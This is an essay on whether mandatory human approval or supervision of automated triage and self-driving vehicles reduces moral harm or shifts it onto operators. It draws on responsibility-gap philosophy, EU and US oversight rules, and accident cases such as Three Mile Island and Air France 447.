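# Does Requiring a Human in the Loop for Automated Driving and Triage Reduce Moral Harm or Shift It?

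## What it means to require a human, and what counts as moral harm

Human oversight of automated decisions means giving a person the task of approving, watching or correcting what a machine decides. Lawmakers, hospitals and vehicle companies often require it where a wrong decision can kill.

In an emergency department, software reads a new patient's age, complaint and vital signs and proposes an urgency category. The category takes effect only when a triage nurse approves it, and the nurse may have just a minute to decide while the waiting room is full. On a public road, a car drives itself while a safety operator employed by the company that runs the car sits behind the wheel. The operator may do nothing for hours, and then has a second or two to take over if the car fails to brake for a pedestrian.

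The machine's decision takes effect if the operator does nothing, but not if the nurse does nothing. The standard vocabulary of human oversight starts from that difference.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the system's decision takes effect only if that person authorises it, as the nurse does. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene, as the operator does. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene in an individual decision once the system is running, though people still designed the system, bought it and set its thresholds.

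Most supervision of driving is on the loop. A driver whose car steers and brakes by itself on the motorway must watch the road throughout (Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body), and a paid safety operator does the same in a more capable vehicle. Level 3 systems are harder to classify because the driver may look away until the car requests a takeover. Nobody is watching between requests, so the person is more a fallback than a supervisor.

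Whether a remote worker is in the loop depends on the decision. If a robotaxi stops at a blocked junction and waits for a worker in an operations centre to choose a way round, that worker is in the loop for that manoeuvre. If a child later runs into the road, the car brakes or fails to brake before anyone in the centre could react, so the worker is out of the loop for that decision. (A worker who steers the car from a distance is its driver.) A company's claim that it keeps humans in the loop may therefore hold for blocked junctions but not for emergency braking.

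The labels also don't specify how much the person can change. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) make finer distinctions using computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. They model the machine as a program that can send questions to a human, and they call a question a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The power to halt the machine does not count. A setup with no real queries is "trivial monitoring". A setup with one real query, whose answer becomes the output, is an "endpoint action". A setup with several, and no limit fixed in advance, is an "involved interaction".

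Under this scheme, a nurse who can only accept or reject the proposed category is a trivial monitor, even though nothing happens without the nurse's approval. A nurse who picks from several categories performs an endpoint action. A nurse who steers the assessment by answering the software's questions throughout has an involved interaction. A hospital's policy could describe all three as "human in the loop".

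Chiodo and colleagues grant that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role, but they model a halt as producing no output. In both triage and driving, a halt has consequences. A patient who hasn't been assigned a triage category is still ill and waiting, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard.

### Three kinds of triage

"Triage" covers three practices, and a human's approval means something different in each.

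Emergency departments, where the nurse in the opening case works, sort patients by urgency. The common scales, such as the Emergency Severity Index in the United States and the Manchester Triage System in Britain, have five levels, and the department expects to treat everyone eventually. Staff most fear under-triage, where, for example, someone with a developing heart attack gets a low priority and deteriorates in the waiting room. Over-triage also harms patients, because moving one person up the queue makes others wait longer.

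In a mass-casualty event, such as a bombing or a train crash, responders have more injured people than they can treat at once and perhaps a minute for each. They typically sort people into those who need treatment immediately, those who can wait, those with minor injuries, and those who are dead or expected to die. The last group can include someone a full trauma team would have saved on an ordinary day.

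Allocating scarce life support is slower and starker. Clinicians or a committee decide who gets a ventilator when there are too few, and a patient who goes without will probably die. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, searched for public guidelines early in the Covid-19 pandemic and found them for only 26 states. Of these, 24 recommended an objective scoring system, most often the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades how badly a patient's organs are failing. Because the formulas differed, a patient with a SOFA score of 6 and a condition likely to kill within a year would have had intermediate priority in Pennsylvania but high priority in New York. Eleven of the guidelines did not specify who should make the decision.

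A triage nurse in an emergency department is mostly checking whether a machine has correctly judged how sick a patient is. When two patients both have a strong claim to the last ventilator, there may be no mistake to catch, and the patient who doesn't get it still has a strong claim to it. Philosophers call this a tragic choice, and it is much less obvious what a human adds to one than to a factual check.

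### What the rules demand

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, classes some uses as high-risk. These include software that handles emergency calls or prioritises emergency services. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that this category expressly includes emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists among its examples software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without performing a clinical assessment or diagnosis.

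Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Confirmation before anyone acts is compulsory only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must each verify the match, with exceptions for policing and border control.

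On a plain reading, Article 14 does not require a nurse to approve each triage category before it takes effect. A hospital could let each category take effect immediately while a nurse monitors the list and corrects it, and that would count as human oversight. Much public discussion does not distinguish prior approval from this kind of monitoring.

None of this binds hospitals or suppliers yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the original date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. Triage software could fall under either date. It may also be a medical device, according to draft Commission guidelines described in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines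 on classifying high risk systems*, and a device that needs an outside conformity assessment gets the later date. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval regime.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, is older and already in force. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and legal authorisation. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. This remedy suits a refused loan better than a place in a queue, because a patient gains little by contesting their place once the wait is over.

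The word "solely" also gives organisations a reason to add a person whose approval is a formality. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns against this in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation, so this point is about how oversight works in practice, not what Article 22 means.

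In the United States, the current disputes are about vehicles and are taking place in states and cities. On 1 October 2026, the Minneapolis City Council voted 7–6 to require a monitor in every robotaxi. FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* describes the monitor as a person with a driving licence and immediate access to steering, braking and acceleration. The mayor vetoed the ordinance. CBS News's *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that an override attempt on 15 October, which needed nine votes, failed 7–5. Minneapolis would have been the first American city with such a rule.

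States differ on whether heavy automated trucks must carry a human. In May 2026, Colorado's legislature passed a bill requiring autonomous trucks above 26,000 pounds to carry a licensed commercial driver who must monitor the system and step in if needed. According to Land Line's *States move to slam brakes on self-driving trucks*, the bill went to a governor who had vetoed a nearly identical one the year before. Alaska's House had by then passed a similar bill for trucks above 10,000 pounds, which was before the state Senate. Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights* explained that Kentucky's requirement of a human aboard the heaviest automated trucks was written to last only through July 2026, though a bill filed this year would have replaced it with a stricter one.

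California's motor vehicle department, by contrast, now lets companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks. The Teamsters union has sued over the change, as CBS News reported in *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. California does require a human within reach. Manufacturers of driverless vehicles must already answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds. Under Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, they must from July 2028 also use remote drivers who are in the United States and hold a valid licence, and send technicians to immobilised vehicles. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) sets out these duties, and adds that the federal government's new national strategy for automated vehicles creates no binding obligations. Most of the humans California requires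 are there to respond to failures rather than prevent them.

These rules have motives besides safety. The sponsors in Minneapolis spoke openly of protecting drivers' jobs, as CBS News reported in *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*. Protecting jobs may be a good reason for a rule, but it needs a separate argument from the one about moral harm.

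### Four kinds of moral harm

"Moral harm" here means any of four things, and different people can bear each of them.

| Kind of harm | What makes it a harm | Who can bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful injury or death | Someone suffers physical harm that others owed it to them to prevent | Patients, passengers, other road users, and the safety operator, who is also in the car |
| Unfair blame | Blame exceeds the control and knowledge a person had | The nurse or operator; sometimes an engineer, a manager, a hospital or a manufacturer |
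| Moral suffering of those who decide | Taking part in the decision, or being unable to change it, wounds a person's conscience | Anyone who approves, supervises or carries out the decision, and those who wrote the rule |
| Disrespect to those decided about | Nobody attends to the person's case, gives reasons or hears an objection, even if the outcome is correct | Patients and their families; road users, more doubtfully |

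The word "wrongful" matters in the first row because a terrible loss may not be a wrong. A patient who dies because every ventilator was in use, after a fair and careful allocation, has perhaps not been wronged, whereas one who dies because software misread a blood pressure and nobody checked has been.

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an overseer who takes the blame for a failure they could barely control. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Legal liability is different from blame, because a court can make a company pay without finding anyone at fault.

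Three terms describe what happens to the people who make these decisions. Moral distress is the suffering of a person who is prevented from doing what they judge right or has to do what they judge wrong. A nurse feels it when they believe a patient should be seen now but their manager discourages overrides.

Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's own moral beliefs. It can occur without any outside constraint. An operator who glanced away before a fatal collision may suffer from it for years, even though nobody stopped them from braking.

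A moral remainder is an obligation that even the best available choice leaves unmet, together with the regret appropriate to it. A doctor who rightly gives the last ventilator to one of two patients still owes the other patient's family at least an honest account and an apology.

### Telling reduction from shifting

The test compares the same decision by the same system with and without the required human, listing every moral harm in each case and who bears it. The requirement reduces harm if the total falls, and shifts it if the bearer changes but the total doesn't fall. The total can also rise if the human's presence creates a harm that nobody bore before.

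Suppose, for example, that triage software working alone puts 50 patients a year in too low a category, and all 50 come to harm. A nurse who must approve each category catches 20 of these errors but introduces 5 by overriding the software when it was right, so 35 patients now come to harm. The nurse also approved the 30 original errors that remained, and in 25 of them nothing on the screen or in the patient's appearance could have revealed the mistake. Without the nurse, families would have taken their questions to the hospital and the supplier. If the hospital now blames the nurse for those 25, the requirement has reduced injury to patients but shifted another harm, blame, onto someone who does not deserve it. Had the nurse caught no errors and introduced none, all 50 patients would still have come to harm, and the requirement would only have shifted the blame.

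People were making such moves long before AI. Piscitello and colleagues found that 15 of 26 state ventilator guidelines recommended a triage committee separate from bedside care, partly to spare the treating clinicians moral distress. This might reduce distress overall, since people who never meet the patient may suffer less than the doctor who does. Or it might only shift the distress to the committee members. The review did not measure anyone's distress, so it can't show which happens.

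The baseline, "without the human", normally means the system running alone, but a requirement can also keep the system from running at all. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, called the Minneapolis proposal "a de facto ban". If that is right, the realistic alternative to a driverless taxi in that city is an ordinary taxi, and the relevant comparison is between the crash records of driverless taxis and human drivers.

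The four kinds of harm cannot simply be added up, because they have no common unit. Deaths can be counted per million miles, but nobody has a defensible rate for converting a month of a nurse's distress into a fraction of a death, and it is unclear whether disrespect to ten thousand correctly sorted patients ever amounts to one injury. The harms also depend on one another. A better override button gives the overseer more control, which affects both how many injuries they prevent and how much of the blame they deserve. Less suffering is also not always an improvement, since something would be missing in a nurse who approved a triage category that proved fatal and felt nothing.

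Harms can still be compared without adding them up. If one harm falls and none rises, the requirement has reduced moral harm. If injuries stay level while blame passes from the manufacturer to the operator, the requirement has shifted moral harm. When some harms fall and others rise, whoever judges the result should state the trade-off. It is easy to accept some distress among nurses if it saves a life, but much harder to accept a nurse's conviction for an error nobody could have caught in exchange for slightly shorter waits.

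## The case for requiring a human decision-maker

Many people want a human to make life-and-death decisions because they expect the human to catch the machine's mistakes. Philosophers who defend the requirement argue from responsibility, judgement, dignity and answerability, and only the argument from judgement depends on the human noticing what the machine missed.

Suppose a man of 58 comes to an emergency department with an aching jaw and nausea. Triage software gives him a low priority without a nurse's involvement, and two hours later he dies of a heart attack in the waiting room. The software was working normally, and its maker had told the hospital roughly how often it would miss such cases. The man's daughter asks who is responsible.

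### Responsibility

When a machine does harm, people normally hold either its operator or its manufacturer responsible. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, used this example to illustrate the general rule that responsibility follows control, which a maker passes to the user by specifying how the product will behave.

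Matthias argued that this rule fails for machines that learn. The maker can't predict what a system will do once it has learned from data, and the hospital can't predict it by reading the manual. If neither had enough control over the outcome, blaming either would be unjust. One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its makers tuned it to almost never miss a cancer, which led to more false alarms. A false alarm harms a healthy patient, but the programmers made the safest choice open to them.

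Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. According to Oimann and Tollon's summary in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Sparrow's view is that such a weapon has too little autonomy to be responsible for what it does, but enough to excuse its programmers and commanders. Sparrow also held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

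Applied to the death in the waiting room, the argument runs:

1. When a decision leads to a death, some person should be fairly responsible for the decision.
2. A person is fairly responsible only if they had enough control and knowledge.
3. When the software decides alone, nobody has enough of either over the individual case.
4. A human approver would have enough of both.
5. Therefore a human should approve each decision.

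Premise 4 does not come from Matthias, who rejected the idea in a footnote. Matthias called it the "trivial solution" to have an expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it, and objected that the cancer software was meant for places that have no expert. Matthias added that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. The lack of experts is not a problem for a nurse in a staffed department, but speed remains one for a safety operator with a second to react. Matthias argues that people lose control over machines that learn, so the argument is an awkward basis for a rule that relies on human control.

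The kind of responsibility that is missing also matters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They note that these gaps can arise without machine learning, because so many people contribute to a large system that no single contribution explains the result. They treat compensation as part of culpability, but it belongs in a separate category because someone can pay compensation without being to blame.

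| What may be missing | After the death in the waiting room | What an approving nurse could add |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: someone who deserves blame | The maker and the hospital may both have taken reasonable care | A culpable person, but only if the nurse could have spotted the error |
| Moral accountability: someone who can explain the decision to others | Nobody can tell the daughter why the software ranked her father low | An explanation, if the nurse had reasons beyond what was on the screen |
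| Public accountability: a public body that explains itself to people who can question and judge it | A public hospital can't explain choices that a contractor's engineers made | Very little, since the nurse chose neither the software nor its thresholds |
| Compensation: someone who pays | The daughter may have nobody at fault to claim against | Nothing that an insurer or a no-fault scheme couldn't provide better |
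| Active responsibility: someone who sees it as their duty to prevent harm | Everyone may assume that somebody else is watching for errors | A person whose job is to look, given time and training |

The nurse's most promising contribution is in the last row, because it comes before the death and might prevent it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide failures of active responsibility into two kinds. People may not realise they have a duty, or they may know it but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it, like soldiers who know the laws of war but have had too little training on a new weapon or can't resist pressure from their superiors. Appointing an approver deals with ignorance of the duty, but it doesn't help a nurse who knows they should check each patient and has 40 people waiting.

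### Is there a gap at all?

Several philosophers deny premise 3. Johannes Himmelreich, whose argument Oimann and Tollon describe, grants that a commander may have no control over a particular harm that an autonomous weapon causes. But the commander does control the risk of such harm, and Himmelreich thinks that is enough for responsibility. The same reasoning applies to the hospital, whose managers knew that the software would rank some sick people too low. If they never tested it on their own patients, or left the waiting room unwatched for two hours, they were negligent and are responsible for the death.

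Heather Roff, who believes there is a responsibility gap, holds that programmers owe a duty of care but can't be responsible for a wrongful outcome unless they knew to some degree that it would occur. If that means knowing the particular outcome, the standard is too strict. A builder who leaves a pit uncovered doesn't know who will fall into it, and nobody thinks this excuses the builder.

But perhaps nobody was negligent. Some sceptics then call the death an accident and see no special problem. Even Matthias accepts that some losses have no culprit. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the cost. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, make a similar comparison with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable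 precautions, and people accept this if the risk is as low as engineers can make it and nobody bears an unfair share. Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about gaps to specify when they occur and why they would be bad. (John Danaher goes further and welcomes some of them.)

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that the comparison with bridges assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for software whose behaviour several companies and users shape. The objection is fair but may be temporary, since professions and courts can develop standards of care. It is also a better argument for writing those standards than for having a nurse approve each decision.

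Another reply starts from the daughter's anger. Peter Strawson argued in 1962 that responsibility is tied to reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If the daughter resents her father's death but there is no one she can legitimately resent for it, something does seem to be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people in this position will feel helpless and lose faith that anyone can put wrongs right. They also cite Danaher's warning that such people may look for a scapegoat.

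Oimann and Tollon's survey of the debate suggests that the reactive attitudes do not prove the gap is real. They separate theories on which the reactive attitudes make people responsible from theories on which responsibility depends on capacities such as control. On theories of the second type, resentment is at best evidence of responsibility. They found nobody who both accepts a theory of the first type and believes in the gap. Daniel Tigard, for instance, follows Strawson and argues that technology creates no gap because the ways people hold one another responsible are varied and can adapt. On that view, the daughter could come to direct her resentment at the hospital. If responsibility depends on control, her resentment may be mistaken. Oimann and Tollon take no position on whether the gap exists.

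### Can a hospital make someone responsible by appointing them?

Suppose the hospital now adds to the nurses' job description that they are responsible for every category they approve. If responsibility depends on control and knowledge, the addition doesn't change how responsible the nurses are, because it doesn't give them any control or knowledge.

A theory based on the reactive attitudes seems to count the nurse as responsible more readily, because it may be enough that everyone holds the nurse responsible. But Oimann and Tollon point out that such a theory would also make small children blameworthy if most people began blaming them, which is absurd. Defenders of these theories usually avoid this result by adding that the reaction must be fitting, meaning that there is a reason of the right kind to feel it. Resentment of a nurse who had no way of knowing about the heart attack isn't fitting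 either. On both types of theory, the job description alone identifies someone to blame but doesn't make that person responsible.

An appointment can still create fair responsibility if it comes with the means to do the job. The nurse might be given several minutes with each patient, training on the software's typical mistakes, and freedom to override it without justifying themselves to a manager. If they then approve the man's low priority without looking up, they have failed in a duty they accepted and could have met. They are culpable, and would not have been without the appointment.

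The nurse, however, is responsible only for the quality of the check. If the man showed no symptoms that an attentive nurse could have recognised, the nurse is no more culpable than the software's makers, and any earlier gap in responsibility remains. The responsibility argument therefore gives the hospital a reason to appoint an approver only for errors that the approver would have a reasonable chance of catching, though the hospital may find it convenient to have one for other errors too.

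### Judgement

Triage software works from inputs that its designers chose in advance, such as age, complaint, pulse and temperature. According to the argument from judgement, a fact outside that list should sometimes change the decision, and nobody can write down all such facts beforehand. A person who is present can notice the fact and understand why it matters, so a person should be able to change the decision.

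Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, describes an automated system that contacts patients after they leave hospital. The system asks about pain, fever and medication, reassures patients, and passes on a warning if an answer crosses a threshold. Wagner accepts that it may catch danger signs, but says a clinician can also interpret an ambiguous answer and "notice what is not said".

A triage nurse might see that a man with an aching jaw is grey and sweating, although he insists it's only toothache. The same nurse might notice that a woman with a sprained wrist lets her partner answer every question. The man's colour is a medical sign that designers could in principle add to an automated system's inputs. The woman's silence may have no bearing on how urgent her wrist is, but it should change how the nurse treats her. The nurse might, for example, find a pretext to speak to her alone.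 Some philosophers hold that moral judgement requires this ability to perceive a fact as a moral consideration. A system with a microphone could record that the partner did all the talking and still not treat that as a reason to protect her.

The argument assumes that the human has information the software lacks. A reviewer in another building who sees only the software's inputs can offer a second opinion on them, but can't see that a patient is sweating.

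People also notice things that shouldn't count, such as a patient's accent or the smell of alcohol. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), which discusses decisions to withdraw life support, reports that clinicians' predictions near the end of life are often inaccurate and that individual judgements about scarce resources are highly prone to bias. Knowing the patient personally doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When patients can't speak for themselves, the people who decide for them misjudge their wishes in a third to a half of cases.

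Whether a human decision-maker improves the decisions overall depends on how often they add a relevant fact and how often they let in an irrelevant one. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a quiet clinic and a crowded emergency department.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity is strongest in tragic choices, such as who gets the last ventilator, because it applies even if the machine's decision is correct.

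Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives a detailed version of it:

1. People whose lives depend on a decision have a claim to recognition respect, which is the respect that everyone deserves simply as a human moral agent.
2. To show it, someone must grasp what the decision means for this particular life and endorse the decision as their own.
3. Software can't do this, however accurate it is.
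4. Therefore people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

Premise 2 requires what Susienka calls bearing the moral weight. Humans can do this partly because they share the patient's vulnerability. They have bodies, and they can fall ill and lose people they love. Software can classify a patient as likely to die, but it cannot understand death as a loss. Using the same software for everyone would treat them all alike, but Susienka denies that this would recognise anyone. The software sorts people by what usually happens to others who resemble them in certain respects, whereas each person deserves a judgement about their own case.

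Susienka thinks that handing over these decisions also damages the people who used to make them. Someone who has to apply a rule to a person in front of them keeps asking whether the rule is good. A doctor who must tell a family that their mother's score was too low for a ventilator may start to doubt the scoring system and campaign to change it. If software allocates the ventilators and a clerk sends the letters, fewer people are prompted to question the system.

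Susienka is writing about judges, doctors and others who already have duties to the people they decide about and who have time to think, so the argument is narrower than "a human should decide about life and death." She treats vehicles and weapons separately because events there often move too fast for anyone to retake control. Nobody can consider the moral weight of a collision in the half second before it happens, so dignity gives little support to a rule requiring safety operators. Triage nurses are an intermediate case. They have a duty of care to each patient, but a nurse who clicks "approve" once a minute may not be showing anyone much recognition. Susienka doubts that the power to override a machine is enough, since people under pressure will usually go along with the machine.

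Doctors also relied on statistics before software did. Most of the American ventilator guidelines that Piscitello and colleagues reviewed called for people to rank patients by a score. If ranking someone by group averages is disrespectful when software does it, it seems nearly as disrespectful when a committee does it by hand. Susienka could reply that the committee members at least make the judgement their own. But that would make respect something that happens in the members' minds, and an unconscious patient would never know whether it had happened.

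The argument also leaves open how much dignity is worth. It holds accuracy equal, and in practice accuracy may not be equal. Suppose a human committee would save 90 out of 100 patients and software would save 92. A right to a human decision then costs two lives, and Susienka gives no way of weighing those lives against the respect shown to the other 98. The argument is most persuasive when the human is about as accurate as the machine, or when there is no single correct answer for either to find. (Experiments can test whether patients feel the difference, but Susienka's claim is about what others owe them.)

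### Answerability

The daughter may want an answer more than someone to blame. She may ask why her father waited two hours, object to what she hears and ask again. Software could produce a fluent explanation of its ranking, but it can't regret the ranking, apologise for it or promise to do better in a way that commits it to anything. The argument from answerability is that people harmed or bereaved by a decision have a claim to reasons from someone they can address in this way, and since only a person can meet that claim, a person must answer for every such decision.

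Being answerable is different from being at fault, since even a doctor who was right to give one patient the last ventilator owes the other patient's family an explanation.

Wagner holds that a patient counts as receiving care only if someone can be answerable for how the patient's needs are interpreted and ranked, and can revise the response as things change. Wagner accepts AI that assists a clinician who remains answerable, but objects to AI that replaces the clinician in dealing with vulnerable patients. One worry is that if patients get used to automated reassurance, hospitals may lower their standard and come to regard care as good whenever the system followed its procedure.

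Requiring a human's approval doesn't automatically solve the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses a deep-learning system for diagnosis and can't explain the result to the patient, because even the system's designers don't fully know how it distinguishes positive cases from negative ones. A nurse could likewise tell the daughter only that the computer suggested a low priority and that nothing seemed wrong with it.

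Human explanations can also be poor. Prince and colleagues point out that clinicians often can't say exactly how they reached a judgement and may construct their reasons afterwards. They also cite research in which doctors sometimes told patients that treatment was futile when the main reason for stopping it was cost. They still insist that doctors or courts must keep final responsibility for these decisions, with AI as an aid.

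These findings weaken the claim that humans give true reasons, but having someone to question is still valuable. A family can challenge a doctor's account, compare it with the notes and ask a coroner or a court to examine it. If the doctor misled them about cost, that is a wrong in itself, and the doctor may face consequences.

A harder question for this argument is whether the person who answers for a decision must also be the one who approved it. The hospital's medical director, who chose the software and studied its failures, could meet the daughter and might tell her much more than a nurse could. The director is the right person to explain why the hospital uses software that misses heart attacks, and that doesn't require a human in the loop. But if she asks why nobody looked at her father, only someone who was there and had the power to move him up the queue could have given her a satisfactory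 answer. The argument supports human approval to the extent that questions about the particular patient matter, and not just questions about the system.

### Different reasons call for different people

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles a human might play in an automated system. The human may correct errors, act as a backup when the system fails, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or take the liability and blame. The human may also slow the process down, help users deal with the system, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or serve only as a sign that a human was involved.

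Each of the four arguments needs a different role from this list, and the roles need different people:

- **Judgement** calls for someone who corrects errors. That person must be near the patient or the road, have information the system lacks and have time to use it.
- **Dignity** calls for someone who takes in what is at stake for the patient, ideally face to face. Skill at spotting software errors is beside the point.
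- **Answerability** calls for someone who understands the decision well enough to explain it, and who will still be available when the family comes back with questions.
- **Responsibility** calls for someone with real power over the outcome. For a single patient that might be a well-supported nurse, but for the choice of software it is whoever could have refused to buy it.

A safety operator in a robotaxi can sometimes correct an error and can take over when the system fails. But the operator can't explain why the software misread a cyclist, and gives the cyclist no more recognition than an ordinary driver would. Requiring an operator in the car is therefore the wrong choice for a city councillor who wants to protect dignity or have crashes explained.

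The roles can also conflict. Slowing the decision down may suit a committee allocating ventilators over an afternoon, but it could kill a patient whose heart attack the software has correctly identified. A nurse who fully took in the stakes of each of a hundred approvals might be too tired to check the last one properly.

If a rule requires human approval but doesn't specify the human's role, the hospital or vehicle company can choose that role. The cheapest option is usually the stand-in, who satisfies the rule, but none of the four arguments for requiring a human decision-maker applies to a stand-in.

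## The case that the requirement moves harm onto the operator

A stand-in adds nothing to a patient's care but can still be blamed when the patient dies. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, gives an example in which drones fly over a disaster site and software assigns each casualty a triage category with a confidence score. A remote operator has to approve the category. Movement, blood, dirt and differences in skin tone make the sensors less reliable. In one study Longo cites, drone-measured heart rates were off by 14.3 beats a minute overall, and the method failed in a third of recordings. The operator's screen shows only a single score, with no indication of these problems.

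The operator approves the triage category with nothing to check it against. If the casualty dies, the log records the approval but not how uncertain the category was or what the operator could have known, so the operator gets the blame. The example is hypothetical and the technology is still mostly at the prototype stage, but a hospital's triage software could easily keep the same kind of log.

Critics of human oversight think many requirements shift harm onto the operator in this way.

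### How the nearest person comes to take the blame

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human in an automated system instead protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame when the system fails.

The argument starts with how automation divides control. Engineers design the system, managers buy it and decide how to run it, software makes most of the moment-to-moment decisions, and an operator watches. After an accident, reporters and officials tend to look for one person's mistake. The operator's is the easiest to find because it came last, and "human error" usually means an error by the operator, not by a designer. The operator therefore takes the blame for things that other people controlled. Blaming the operator also makes the technology seem sound, so the people who built and chose it are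 held less responsible.

Elish shows how ordinary aviation rules move harm onto the operator without anyone planning it. An American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" over it, and its wording has stayed the same for decades while autopilots have taken over most of the flying. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency. Certification doesn't cover the handover itself, so if the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard and only the pilot can officially have failed. A rule that puts a safety operator in every robotaxi could have the same effect if regulators assessed the car and the operator separately.

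### What the operators could have known

Elish's two main cases are a nuclear accident and a plane crash. In March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania were clearing a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the cooling water. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and water drained out of the cooling system. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and switched them off. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium melted.

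The operators knew that something was wrong but could not see what. No instrument in the control room showed the level of cooling water directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Someone had also left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator showed that either. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running. Even so, a *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later blamed the accident "primarily on human error". A presidential commission described problems throughout the system but also concluded that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

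The commission may have been right about that. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the plant would probably have saved itself. Elish uses the case to show that the blame was unfair, but it also suggests that the operators' power to override the system made the physical accident worse. In this instance, having humans on the loop may have increased two kinds of moral harm at once: the danger to people nearby and the unfair blame. (No deaths were directly attributed to the meltdown.)

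The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had better information. In June 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot can't work without those readings, so it disconnected and left the pilots in control of a plane whose computer no longer protected it against a stall. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, which stalled it. Every pilot learns to recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, and at first they had enough height to do so. All 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

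Several features of the plane made it harder for the pilots to respond correctly. Their controls gave no physical feedback, so neither could feel that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the nose rose too far, the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses and had little practice flying by hand. Elish concludes that the crew had enough information to recover, but that the system had left them badly prepared to use it. The official French investigation cited several causes, including training and the way the plane gave feedback, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

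In May 2026, however, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The court found that Airbus had underestimated the problem with the sensors and that Air France had failed to train its pilots for it. It didn't rule out pilot error, but the presiding judge said "nothing can be held against them". The ruling reversed a 2023 acquittal and isn't final, because both companies plan to appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026).

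If the ruling stands, it contradicts the idea that the law always holds the nearest human liable. It doesn't refute Elish, who wrote about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and set legal liability aside. The ruling also took 17 years. Throughout that time, both companies blamed pilot error, and the pilots, who had died in the crash, couldn't respond.

Elish gives another counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients said they were in pain. The press blamed the computer. News of the accidents came out nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that operators are most likely to take the blame straight after a sudden and well-publicised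 accident. It also matters that the Therac-25 plainly failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 behaved as designed.

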